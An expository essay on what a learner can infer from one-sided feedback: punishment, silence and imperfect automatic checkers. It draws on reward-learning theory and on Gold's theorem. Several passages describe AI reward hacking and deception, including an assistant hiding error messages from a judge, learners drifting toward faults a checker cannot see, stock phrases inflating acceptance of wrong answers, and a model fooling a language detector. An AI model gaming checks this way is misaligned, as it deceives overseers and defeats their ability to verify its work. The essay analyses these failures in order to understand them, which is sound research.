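# Learning from Failure Signals and Silence: What One-Sided Feedback Tells a Learner About the Trainer's Aim

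## Praise, blame and silence as signals to a learner

People teach dogs, robots and language models partly by reacting to what they do. Often a trainer only objects to mistakes, or only praises successes, and is otherwise silent. The learner then has to work out what the trainer wants from incomplete feedback, and the silence may matter as much as the reactions.

In a small example, a learner has four possible actions, A, B, C and D, and the trainer wants exactly one of them. The trainer says "no" to some mistakes and otherwise says nothing. The learner tries A and C and gets a "no" each time. It tries B and gets no response, and it never tries D. If the trainer's "no" is always correct, A and C are ruled out. B and D both remain, and unless the silence after B counts as evidence, the feedback doesn't favour either. The trainer's aim is *underdetermined*, meaning that several different aims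 fit all the feedback equally well. More "no"s to A and C would not change that.

The trainer and the learner can each be a person or a machine. A *policy* is a rule that says which action the learner takes in each situation, and the *target policy* is the one the trainer wants it to have. With only one situation, a policy is a single action, but the number of possible policies grows quickly as situations are added. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people to train a cartoon dog in the middle of a screen. A rat appeared at one of twelve places around the edge, and the dog could run to any of the four sides. A policy for this dog is a list of twelve choices, so there are 4¹², or nearly 17 million, possible policies. The target policy is the one in which the dog always runs to the side the rat came from. Some researchers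 define a policy more loosely. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) define it as the probability of each action in each situation, so a learner can favour one action without always choosing it.

*Explicit feedback* is praise or punishment from the trainer. Punishment can be as mild as a "no" or a failing mark. *Silence* is the absence of explicit feedback after an action the trainer could have judged.

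What the learner concludes also depends on its *prior*, which is what it believes, or is inclined to do, before the feedback arrives. If it starts out giving A a 20% chance of being the wanted action, B 10%, C 10% and D 60%, and it ignores silence, then ruling out A and C after the two "no"s leaves D with 60/70, or about 86%, and B with about 14%. The learner favors D over B entirely because of its prior, since the feedback didn't distinguish between them. A learner that started with the figures for B and D swapped would end up just as confident of B after the same feedback.

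People teach with praise and blame mostly because judging is easier than showing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still say what went wrong. But somebody has to decide what the signals mean. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, argues that every algorithm of this kind rests on an interpretation of the trainer, even if its designer never stated one. If a trainer mostly disapproves, a learner that only tries to collect approval and avoid disapproval could do well by hiding its mistakes, or by being so tiresome that the trainer gives up. A learner that treats each signal as a comment on the action it just took has no reason to do either, and it can learn a lot from a very negative trainer about what not to do.

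### Training strategies

Trainers differ in which actions they respond to. A *training strategy* is how often a trainer gives explicit feedback on correct actions and how often on incorrect ones. Loftin and colleagues sort trainers into four types by whether each rate is more than half, labeled "usually" in the table below.

| Strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | What silence suggests |
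|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually praise | Usually punishment | Little |
| Reward-focused | Usually praise | Usually silence | The action was wrong |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punishment | The action was right |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | Little |

Dog training is an everyday example. Many trainers give treats freely and rarely punish. They often add a clicker, whose sound works as a reward because the dog has learned to connect it with food, as Hall, Johnston and colleagues (2021) explain in *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*. If such a trainer says "down" and the dog sits, it gets no treat and can take that as a sign that sitting was wrong. If the trainer only ever scolds and doesn't respond when the dog sits, the lack of response means that sitting was fine.

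A learner that misjudges the trainer's type will misread silence. If it mistakes a reward-focused trainer for a punishment-focused one, it treats silence after an error as approval and keeps repeating the error. It would do better to ignore silence altogether, though it would then lose any information the silence carried.

The four types are coarse. A trainer who praises nine correct actions in ten and punishes six mistakes in ten counts as balanced, but she stays silent after four mistakes in ten and only one correct action in ten, so her silence is still evidence of a mistake. The trainer in the four-action case is also hard to classify, because she says "no" to "some" mistakes. She is punishment-focused if she punishes most of them and inactive if she doesn't.

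### What silence after action B can mean

In the four-action case, the choice between B and D depends entirely on one silence, which can be interpreted in at least five ways.

Silence can mean "right". If the trainer objects to every mistake she sees, the learner can conclude from her silence that B is right and should stick with it.

Silence can also mean "wrong". Perhaps this trainer says "no" only to bad mistakes and would have praised the action she wanted. Since no praise came, the same record now leads to the opposite conclusion, that B is wrong and D is the only action left.

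Silence can also mean "good enough". A driving instructor with a second brake pedal lets a pupil wander some distance from the middle of the lane and steps in only when the car gets near the edge. As long as she keeps her foot off the brake, the pupil knows that the car's position is tolerable, but not that it is the best one. If the trainer treats B like this, the learner can safely repeat B, though the trainer may still prefer D. This reading doesn't fit the model Loftin and colleagues use, in which an action is either correct or incorrect, with no degrees of correctness, and so can't be tolerable but second best.

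Silence can also mean that the trainer was not looking. Loftin and colleagues point out that when people give feedback in real time, it is not always clear whether they are teaching or just watching. Zhang and colleagues mention learning methods that explicitly allow for an inattentive trainer. If the trainer looked away during B, the learner learns nothing about B or D from the silence.

Finally, the trainer may have watched closely and still mean "I cannot tell". Cederborg describes a robot that is trying to find out whether it may sweep dust under the rug, and a trainer who inspects the flat afterwards and judges it by how clean it looks. Even praise from this trainer would be hard to interpret, and silence is no better. (His suggested remedy is that the robot should sweep the dust under the rug while the trainer happens to be watching.)

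Automatic checks have the same weakness. A program that fails a test contains a bug, but one that passes may still contain a bug that the tests miss. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability, meaning that rejection is reliable evidence of failure but acceptance shows only that the check found nothing wrong. They treat a pass as no verdict, even though the software may well record it as a 1, as if it were praise.

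A little arithmetic shows how three of these readings relate. Suppose B and D start out equally likely, the trainer never objects to the wanted action, and she objects to a mistake with probability *c*. After the silence, the probability that B is the wanted action is

1 / (2 − *c*).

If she catches every mistake, *c* is 1 and B is certain, because silence then means "right". If she is not looking, *c* is 0 and B stays at one half. If she catches two mistakes in three, *c* is two thirds and B rises to three quarters. So an action that passes an imperfect check gains some credit, but how much depends on *c*, which the learner seldom knows. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem with automatic checks, where the share of accepted answers that are wrong is hard to observe during training.

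People can also agree on what silence means. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, told human trainers that the learner would take their silence as positive or as negative, and compared different ways for the learner to interpret it. The meaning of silence also depends on the trainer's options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) argues that a person who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it or speak to it, and that this decision is evidence about what the person wants. By the same reasoning, a trainer who has both a "yes" and a "no" button and presses neither has chosen to give neither praise nor blame. If she has only a "no" button, the learner can infer nothing from the absence of praise, because she could not have given any.

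### Two meanings of "negative reinforcement"

In psychology, reinforcement is anything that makes a behaviour more frequent, and punishment is anything that makes it less frequent. "Positive" means that the consequence adds something, and "negative" means that it takes something away. Negative reinforcement therefore makes a behaviour more frequent by removing something unpleasant. Heidenreich and Pedersen (2026), in *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare*, apply it to animals that are afraid of their keepers. The keeper steps back when the animal is calm, and the animal is calm more often because calmness makes the keeper go away. They complain that animal trainers regularly confuse negative reinforcement with punishment.

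Recent work on language models uses "negative reinforcement" to mean something close to the opposite of what psychologists mean by it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) start from a common training method that gives a model's answer +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is incorrect. They keep only the −1 half, which they call negative sample reinforcement. This training makes wrong answers less likely by adding a penalty, so a psychologist would call it punishment, specifically positive punishment. A plainer name is *failure-only training*, because the method penalizes wrong outputs and makes no update for right ones.

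The psychological labels are also imprecise. Loftin and colleagues say the reward-focused strategy roughly matches positive reward combined with negative punishment, which counts a treat the dog never received as one the trainer took away. Hall and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether to drop the distinction between positive and negative.

### Two disputes

One dispute is whether a learner can work out what the trainer wants if it only ever finds out what was wrong.

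Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that negative signals can achieve much of alignment, because people's preferences depend on context in ways nobody can fully write out, while errors, such as a false statement or a leaked private detail, are discrete and can be checked one at a time. Each new prohibition rules out some responses and never readmits any, so after enough prohibitions the remaining responses should be "approximately acceptable". Cheng says this approach may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone.

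Some of the disagreement arises because "approximately acceptable" is a lower standard than matching the target policy. Once A and C are ruled out, the learner meets Cheng's standard if B and D are both tolerable. But it still hasn't learned which of the two the trainer wants, and if only one is acceptable, it may well pick the other.

Xu and colleagues object that penalising an answer does not specify which answers should replace it. The probabilities a model gives to its possible answers add up to one, so when a penalised answer loses probability, other answers must gain it, and some of those may be fresh mistakes. The problem is worst when every answer the model tried has failed, because none of them is left for it to move towards. Zhu and colleagues reply, in effect, that the model's prior supplies the direction, since the probability goes to alternatives that were already plausible under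 that prior. These positions are compatible, and much of the dispute is about how good the prior is. Removing errors is enough for a learner that already leans towards the right answer, but a learner with a poor prior can drop one error after another without ever reaching it.

Designers also disagree about what silence means. Some score it as zero, halfway between praise and punishment, and others have the learner ignore it. Loftin and colleagues argue that silence can be as informative as an explicit signal once the learner knows the trainer's strategy, and they support this with a probability model of how trainers behave. Explicit signals can be ambiguous too. A trainer who says "no" might be judging the action itself or comparing it with what the learner usually does.

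How a designer treats silence also affects whether failure signals are enough to identify the trainer's aim. If a trainer says "no" to every mistake and nothing else, a learner that knows this can count silence as approval, so it finds out whether each action it tries was right. If the learner doesn't know this, or if the trainer lets a few mistakes through, the same "no"s can leave it unable to choose between the options she hasn't rejected.

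## What a trainer who only punishes leaves undetermined

A trainer who only says "no" can still reveal exactly what she wants if she always punishes every action except the best one and the learner knows this. The learner can then identify the best action from a single silence. If it has heard "no" after three of four possible actions, it can also work out that the fourth is right without trying it. For the cartoon dog with twelve rat positions and four sides to run to, at most 36 "no"s would be enough to identify one policy from nearly 17 million.

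A learner's ability to infer the trainer's aim depends as much on knowing how the trainer gives feedback as on the trainer's diligence. In *A social learning formalism for learners*, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014) start with a learner that knows exactly how the trainer's aims turn into signals and can therefore weigh each possible aim by how well it predicted the feedback. They then drop that assumption, so the learner has to work out the aim and how the trainer signals it together.

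Suppose a learner thinks its trainer is equally likely to punish every mistake or to punish nothing. If it tries B and isn't punished, it can raise its estimate that B is right only from 25% to 40%. Trying B again gives it no new information. But if it then tries A and is punished, it learns that the trainer punishes every mistake, so B must be right.

Real trainers rarely meet this standard. They miss mistakes, let mediocre actions pass, see only some situations, and sometimes punish actions that were fine.

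### Missed mistakes

Suppose four actions start out equally likely to be the right one, and the trainer punishes a share *p* of mistakes but never the right action. After one silence, the chance that the action is right is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75(1 − *p*)).

The 0.25 is the chance that the learner picked the right action, and the other term is the chance that it picked a wrong one and the trainer didn't punish it. If she punishes half of all mistakes, the answer is 0.40. If she punishes nine in ten, it is 0.77, so even with this fairly strict trainer, the learner still has almost a one in four chance of being wrong.

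Automatic checkers can do much worse than nine in ten. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checking language models' answers, reports that one model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. If a quarter of the answers it checked were right, only about 45% of the answers it accepted would be right.

The obvious remedy is to try the action again, but whether that helps depends on why the trainer misses mistakes. She may look away at random, in which case each attempt gives her another chance to catch a mistake, or she may have a blind spot and miss some faults every time. The table compares two trainers who each miss half of all mistakes.

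| Silences after the same action | Chance it is right, if misses are independent | Chance it is right, if half of the possible faults are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

A trainer with the blind spot says "no" to a visible fault the first time it occurs and never says "no" to an invisible one. A learner that knows only that its trainer misses half of all mistakes cannot tell which column applies.

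*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of programs that check mathematics answers, describes a checker with a blind spot. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the number was 10,000 or more, and none when the number was smaller, because its tolerance grew in proportion to the number. Running the checker repeatedly would not catch these errors.

Adding more judges helps less than it would if they were independent, because they tend to share blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading language models, used as judges, are together worth about two independent votes. If each judge caught half of all mistakes, silence from nine independent judges would give a probability of 0.99, but silence from two would give only 0.57.

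Punishment also shifts the learner towards faults the trainer can't see. In the blind-spot example, 37.5% of the learner's first attempts have an invisible fault. Once the learner has dropped everything that was punished, the share rises to 60%, yet the trainer sees no faults. A learner under enough pressure may find such gaps even where they are rare at first. According to *Checking the Checkers*, adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the rate at which the model Llama-3-70B accepted wrong answers to 80.6% on average.

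The best formal treatment of blind spots is *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024). In their main example, an assistant installs software and a person judges it by reading the log. The assistant can hide error messages, so she can't tell from a clean log whether anything went wrong. She compares pairs of logs and picks the one she thinks reflects the better run. The learner gets unlimited comparisons, which are richer feedback than a "no", and knows exactly what the judge believes when she sees each log.

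Lang and colleagues prove that this can still be too little. The judge's choices depend only on the average value of the runs that could have produced a log, weighted by how likely she thinks each run is. Any change to the values that keeps all these averages the same also keeps her feedback the same. In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. If she thinks the two equally likely and their average value is 5, the true values could be 5 and 5, or −95 and 105. A learner could therefore fit her feedback perfectly and still conclude that hiding errors is very good. Her "no"s would leave the same ambiguity if she based them on the same logs.

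Random noise in what the judge sees need not cause this problem. Lang and colleagues show that unlimited feedback still determines the values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect what the learner should do, if different runs produce different patterns of noise and the judge reasons correctly about her observations. They also simulated four cases to test whether it helps a learner to allow for the judge's limited view. A learner that did so found the best policy in three cases, while an ordinary learner found it in none. In one of those three, the theory predicted that the feedback would remain ambiguous, and they attribute the success there to luck.

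The learner can sometimes overcome a blind spot by changing what the trainer sees. For example, when the cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug in front of its owner, it can learn from her reaction whether she wants a clean flat or only one that looks clean.

### Actions that are good enough to escape punishment

A trainer can punish every action she means to punish and still not show the learner which action is best. Suppose actions A, B, C and D are worth 10, 9, 6 and 1 to her, and she punishes anything worth less than 5. She then punishes only D. Her feedback doesn't rank A, B and C, however many times the learner tries them and even if it knows her exact threshold. If it picks one of them at random, it gets 8.3 on average instead of 10. Raising the threshold to 9.5 would single out A, but then the trainer has to be able to tell a 9 from a 10.

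A less consistent trainer can reveal more. In *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, He, Chen and An (2020) replace the sharp threshold with a chance of punishment that rises with the distance between the learner's action and the one the trainer prefers. In the version they use for their experiments, the chance of punishment at distance *d* is approximately

μ(1 − e^(−*d*²/2σ²)),

where μ is the highest chance of punishment and σ controls how quickly her tolerance runs out. (The full formula includes a tiny chance of punishing even the preferred action.) With μ and σ both set to 1, she punishes an action one step away 39% of the time and an action two steps away 86% of the time. One silence still says little, but a learner that tries each action repeatedly can rank them by how often she objects. This works only if her objections really do track distance. If she objects more often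 to whatever is most conspicuous, the learner will get a ranking of conspicuousness.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves something similar for people who compare two behaviours. If a judge always picks the better one, unlimited comparisons reveal at most the order of the values. If she makes more errors when the values are close, and the errors follow a particular formula, their frequency reveals the size of the gap. With one common setting of that formula, she picks a behaviour worth 10 over one worth 9 about 73% of the time, and over one worth 6 about 98% of the time. An infallible judge would pick the 10 every time in both cases, so the learner could not tell that the gaps differ.

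The size of the gaps between values matters when outcomes are uncertain. A sure 6 is better than a coin toss between 10 and 1, which averages 5.5. If the 6 were a 4, the order of the three values would be the same, but the coin toss would be better. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the judge's errors and on having unlimited data.

### Actions and situations nobody tried

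Feedback covers only what the learner has done. Suppose the rat never appears at three of its twelve positions while people train the dog. Even if the dog learns the other nine perfectly, 4³ = 64 policies still fit all the feedback. More punishment at those nine positions won't reduce that number. If the rat later appears at one of the other three, the dog's action will depend on its prior, or on whatever rule it has generalised from the familiar positions.

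The flawless trainer who punishes everything but the best action leaves a similar gap. Her feedback is the same whether actions A, B, C and D are worth 10, 9, 6 and 1 or 10, 1, 6 and 9. The learner knows that A is best, but if A becomes impossible, it can't tell whether to switch to B or D.

Researchers in reward learning call this problem *partial identifiability*. They usually describe the trainer's aim as a reward function, which scores each step the learner takes, and ask which reward functions fit the data. Most of their theorems concern demonstrations and comparisons, not punishment alone, but demonstrations are a useful benchmark because they show the learner what to do as well as what to avoid.

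Skalse and colleagues prove that even a complete record of optimal behaviour determines the reward function only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. Some of these changes are harmless. For example, potential shaping might give the learner 5 points for entering a room and take away 5 for leaving, which gives no route an advantage if later points count as much as earlier ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no amount of expert data can remove this kind of ambiguity without further assumptions.

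Other changes are more worrying. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the mathematics to a much broader class of situations and actions, finds that the reward can also vary on cases the expert's behaviour never reaches. Skalse and colleagues point out a limit to this variation. If an optimal expert could go somewhere and doesn't, the rewards there can't be high enough to make going there better. So the learner learns that the place isn't worth visiting, but hardly anything about what to do if it ends up there by accident.

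Familiar actions can also become a problem if their consequences change. Suppose a lever releases a red or a green ball with equal probability, and feedback reveals only that pulling it is worth 4 on average. Both balls might be worth 4, or red might be worth 0 and green 8. The difference doesn't matter until somebody rebuilds the machine to release only red balls. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for a wide range of feedback types, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. The proof assumes that rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. The researchers suggest collecting feedback in several environments, which can rule out reward functions that feedback from a single environment cannot distinguish.

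*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the same difficulty for an observer who has watched an agent act but may be unable to tell which model of the world the agent is using. The observer can then derive a set of actions the agent might take in new conditions, but not always a single prediction.

### Punishing one good policy for not being another

So far, we have assumed that the trainer punishes only bad actions. But a trainer who has one good policy in mind may punish any departure from it, including departures that are just as good. For example, a driving instructor who always takes the main road might say "no" when a pupil turns into an equally quick side street. A pupil who believes every "no" will never take that street again. Simulated teachers can also punish good play in this way.

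This matters only if the learner can't carry out the trainer's favourite policy, or if the alternative was actually better. More feedback of the same kind just makes the learner surer that the alternative is wrong.

Automatic checkers reject good answers too, and *Where the Verifier Fails* notes that the model is then penalised for behaviour that should be rewarded. In one test reported in *Checking the Checkers*, a model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, which had been artificially corrupted, but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If a quarter of all the answers were right, a rejected answer would still have a 12% chance of being right, and an accepted one would have a 91% chance. This is the opposite of a software test, where a failure is conclusive but a pass isn't. A learner that treated every rejection by this checker as final would discard many good answers.

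How much harm a trainer does by punishing good options depends on whether any of them go unpunished. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every answer written in English, right or wrong. It still rewarded right answers in other languages, so the models weren't learning from punishment alone. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. Another, OLMo, fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Someone setting mathematics problems in English would hardly have wanted either result. If a checker rejects every answer in some domain, training on that domain can at best leave the model where it was.

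One remedy is to recheck rejected answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which a small model called TinyV did this for a rule-based checker, with reported improvements in training. Another remedy is to test the checker before relying on it. *Where the Verifier Fails* does this by rewriting a known right answer in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. If the checker rejects the new version, the checker is wrong. An overall error rate is less useful here because it shows that the checker rejects some right answers but not which ones.

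### When "acceptable" is all the trainer wants

The trainer may not care about what punishment leaves undetermined. Cheng claimed only that negative signals lead to "approximately acceptable" responses, and a trainer who is happy with a response that scores 9 loses little if the learner never finds one that scores 10.

Skalse and colleagues give an exact test for this reply. Feedback is sufficient for a purpose if any two aims that would produce the same feedback also give the same answer to the learner's question. The trainer with the threshold of 5 would give the same feedback whether A, B, C and D were worth 10, 9, 6 and 1 or 6, 9, 10 and 1. The best action differs between the two cases, so the learner can't identify it from her feedback. But the acceptable actions are A, B and C in both cases, so punishment is enough if she only wants to teach which actions are acceptable.

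The trainer with a blind spot fails the same test, because it stays silent after both a right action and one with a hidden fault that makes it unacceptable. Lowering the standard from "best" to "acceptable" therefore solves the threshold problem but not the problem of invisible faults. It also doesn't help with untried situations, since a policy can be acceptable everywhere the trainer looked and terrible elsewhere. Wrongful punishment matters less under the lower standard, provided that at least one acceptable action goes unpunished and the learner can carry it out.

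The test gives only a yes or a no, but Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much loss the ambiguity could cause. They take every reward function that fits the feedback, find the largest loss each choice could bring under any of them, and recommend the choice whose largest loss is smallest. They object that most existing methods pick one of the fitting reward functions arbitrarily and treat it as true.

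In the threshold example, suppose the learner knows that no action is worth more than 10. Any action that escaped punishment is worth at least 5, so the learner loses at most 5 by committing to one of them. Choosing among the three at random reduces the worst average loss to 3.3. If the trainer raised her threshold to 9 and the learner found an action that escaped punishment, it would lose at most 1 by choosing that action. A trainer who accepts a loss of 1 could then stop giving feedback, but with a threshold of 5 she could not. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that when even the most cautious choice risks too large a loss, the learner needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

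In some tasks, the whole aim is to avoid harm. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) sets up a framework in which the only feedback is an alarm that either sounds or doesn't. In one of its examples, an action sometimes earns 5 points and sometimes brings a severe penalty. A learner that remembers the 5 points may keep repeating the action and incurring the penalty, while one that receives only the alarm can learn to leave the action alone. The alarm doesn't show which safe action is best, but the learner doesn't need that information to avoid harm.

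A learner can often avoid every punishment by doing nothing. As *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* observes, a robot that never moves complies perfectly with "Do not go into the water". Most people who gave that order would not accept this. The robot could infer that from what they didn't say, because somebody who wanted it to stay still would probably have told it to. A trainer whose only signal is "no" can't tell it to stay still, so the robot can't make the same inference, and she would have to punish it for standing still as well.

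## How much more data a learner needs when told only that it was wrong

Suppose a learner has *k* equally likely options and exactly one is right. If it tries one and is told "right", it has found the answer, but if it is told "wrong", it can rule out only that option and has *k* − 1 left. In information theory, one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so "right" provides log₂ *k* bits and "wrong" provides log₂(*k*/(*k* − 1)) bits.

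| Options | Bits from "right" | Bits from "wrong" | Average bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.415 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.152 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

The information from repeated "wrong"s adds up. If a learner tries four options in turn and hears "wrong" three times, the answers give it 0.415, 0.585 and 1 bit, each worth more than the last because fewer options remain. The total is 2 bits, the same as from a single "right" on the first try. With a thousand options, the learner may need to hear "wrong" 999 times to identify the correct one.

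The last column weights the information in each answer by how often that answer comes up. For four options, the average is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415, or 0.81 bits. A punishment-focused trainer who objects to every mistake gives 0.415 bits with each "no" and 2 bits with each silence, while a reward-focused trainer who praises every right action gives 2 bits with praise and 0.415 with silence. The average is the same for both, so a learner that knows which trainer it has learns equally fast from either.

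Praise and correction differ again when trainers miss things. With four options, a trainer who misses half of all mistakes gives an average of 0.20 bits per trial. One who forgets to praise half of all right actions gives 0.29, because any praise she does give still identifies the right action.

"Right" gives more information than "wrong" in the table only because right actions are rare. If only one of the four actions is forbidden, a "no" identifies it and gives 2 bits, while a "yes" gives 0.415 bits. In general, swapping a set with its complement swaps the roles of positive and negative examples. Cheng's proposal to align models by prohibition therefore looks efficient where errors are few and inefficient where nearly everything is an error, as with the final answer to a mathematics problem.

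### Learning from positive examples alone

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied the reverse of a trainer who only says "no". He asked whether a learner could identify a language from correct sentences alone. A language here is a set of sentences, but a set of numbers works equally well, because the proof that Johnson (2004) gives in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* doesn't depend on what the sentences are like.

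The trainer lists members of the target set in any order, with repeats allowed, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner names a set. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the target set. It doesn't have to know that it has succeeded, and it can take as long as it needs.

Gold proved that for some families of sets, no learner can succeed on every member. One such family consists of {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. To defeat a given learner, the trainer repeats 1 until the learner names {1}, then alternates 1 and 2 until it names {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. If the learner never names one of these sets, {1, …, *n*}, she keeps listing those *n* numbers forever, and the learner has failed on that set. If it names each one in turn, she ends up listing every number, so the target is the set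 of all positive whole numbers. The learner fails on that set too, because it changes its guess infinitely often.

Positive examples can only correct a guess that is too small. If the learner guesses "all numbers" and the target is {1, …, 10}, every example it sees will fit its guess.

The learner can identify any target in this family from failure signals alone, but not from success signals alone. Suppose the trainer lists only numbers outside the target. The learner can guess "all numbers" until the first "no", and after that guess that the target stops just below the smallest number the trainer has rejected. It can lower this guess only a finite number of times, so it ends up with the right set.

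But if we replace every set with its complement, the result is reversed. The target is now "everything above *n*" or nothing at all. A learner that hears "no" to 1, 2, 3 and so on can never rule out that the trainer forbids everything, so by Gold's argument it must fail on some target. Neither kind of signal is better in general, because the answer depends on which aims the learner has to tell apart.

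Producing new members of the target set is easier than identifying the set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan study this goal in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), where the target must be infinite. As *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) recounts, they proved that it can be achieved from positive examples for every family whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that a generator only has to stay inside some safe part of the target, while identification requires its whole boundary. For example, after seeing 6, 12 and 18, a learner can safely offer 24 without knowing whether the target is the even numbers or the multiples of six.

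Judging someone else's output is harder than producing your own when you have only correct examples to learn from. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting a language model's false outputs from such examples is as hard as Gold's identification problem. Detection is always possible if the detector also receives examples labelled as wrong.

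People often cite Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with knowledge of grammar, since they seem to learn without much correction. Johnson thinks the theorem doesn't support this conclusion. Gold's learner has to succeed on every possible sequence of examples, while a child hears ordinary conversation and only needs to learn something close to the language spoken around them.

### The price of hearing only "right" or "wrong"

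Gold's theorem concerns whether learning is possible at all, while a separate line of research measures how many mistakes the learner makes. Items arrive one at a time, and the learner assigns one of *k* labels to each. With full feedback it sees the correct label after each guess, but with *bandit feedback* it finds out only whether the guess was right. Some rule in a known collection gives the correct label for every item, but an adversary chooses the items. The learner's score is the number of mistakes the adversary can force.

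For the cartoon dog, the adversary can force all 36 possible "no"s under bandit feedback, but only 12 mistakes under full feedback, one for each rat position. The dog can therefore be forced to make three times as many mistakes, a factor of *k* − 1, when it isn't told the right answer.

The increase can be larger if what is right in one situation depends on what is right in others. Auer and Long (1999), in *Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and Without Queries*, bounded it at a factor of roughly 2*k* ln *k* for large *k*. Long halved that to *k* ln *k* in *New bounds on the price of bandit feedback* (2017) and argued that no learner could improve on it by more than a constant factor. *A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (2021) found and repaired a flaw in his proof of that second claim.

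To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose there are ten labels and 1,000 possible rules, and the learner always guesses the label that most of the remaining rules favour. Each "wrong" eliminates at least a tenth of those rules, so the learner makes at most 65 mistakes. The dog's progress speeds up because each "wrong" shortens the list for that rat position. But when the rules link different situations, the adversary may be able to switch to a new item on which the remaining rules are again split evenly between ten labels, so that each "wrong" eliminates only a tenth of them. Under full feedback, each mistake would eliminate nine tenths, and three mistakes would be enough.

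These figures are for a learner whose guesses the adversary can predict. In *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) proved that a learner that randomises its guesses can reduce the penalty to a level proportional to *k*, and that this is the best possible in general. The difference in bits per guess, shown in the table, may explain why. An adversary that can foresee every guess can make them all wrong, so with 1,000 labels the learner gets 0.0014 bits per guess. An unpredictable learner is occasionally right, which raises the average to 0.011 bits, about eight times as much.

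The gap between learners with full feedback and those told only whether they were right also narrows when no rule fits perfectly, because then even the learner with full feedback keeps making mistakes. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, put the ratio of their error rates at about √*k* in that case, ignoring logarithmic factors. With two labels there is no gap, because "wrong" reveals the correct label.

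Most learners don't face an adversary. Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, assume that items arrive at random. In their example, each patient with a new virus responds to exactly one of *k* available drugs, and doctors find out only whether the drug they tried worked. Doctors who guess at random are right once in *k* tries, so they need about *k* patients to find the drug that works for one of them. A better method is to use the early results to halve the list of plausible drugs for each kind of patient, guess only from the shorter list, and repeat.

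Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number of examples a learner needs under bandit feedback depends, up to logarithmic factors, on the total number of wrong alternatives across all situations. Under full feedback, it depends on the number of situations. For the dog these numbers are 36 and 12. If the dog already knew that only two sides were plausible for each rat position, both would be 12, and it would need almost no extra examples when told only "right" or "wrong". A good prior can therefore supply most of the information missing from "wrong".

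Hearing "right" or "wrong" can sometimes teach a learner more than a demonstration does. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks such as proving a theorem, where several answers may be correct and any one of them will do. One of its examples has three labels and two possible cases. In the first case, label 1 is correct for every item, and so is either label 2 or label 3, depending on the item. In the second, labels 2 and 3 are both correct for every item and label 1 never is. A learner that tries label 1 once and hears "right" can answer 1 from then on. If it hears "wrong", it can always answer 2. But a learner that only watches a demonstrator who never uses label 1 can't tell which case it is in, however many demonstrations it sees, because each one shows that one answer is correct but not whether the others are.

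### Labels that name a wrong class

Unlike a bandit learner, the learner in *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) can't choose which option to ask about. Each picture in its training data comes with one class the picture does *not* belong to, such as "not a 7". These *complementary labels* are easier to collect than ordinary ones because a worker doesn't have to search a long list for the right class. With ten classes, each provides about 0.15 bits of information, compared with 3.32 for an ordinary label.

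Such labels can still be enough to learn the right classes if the wrong ones come up evenly. Suppose the worker picks uniformly among the nine wrong digits. For pictures that are clearly a 4, "not a 4" never appears, and each of the other nine labels appears a ninth of the time. In general, if a picture has probability *p* of belonging to a class, the label denying that class appears with frequency

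(1 − *p*) / (*K* − 1),

where *K* is the number of classes. A learner that can estimate these frequencies can work backwards to *p*. In effect, it finds the right class by noticing which one nobody ever denies.

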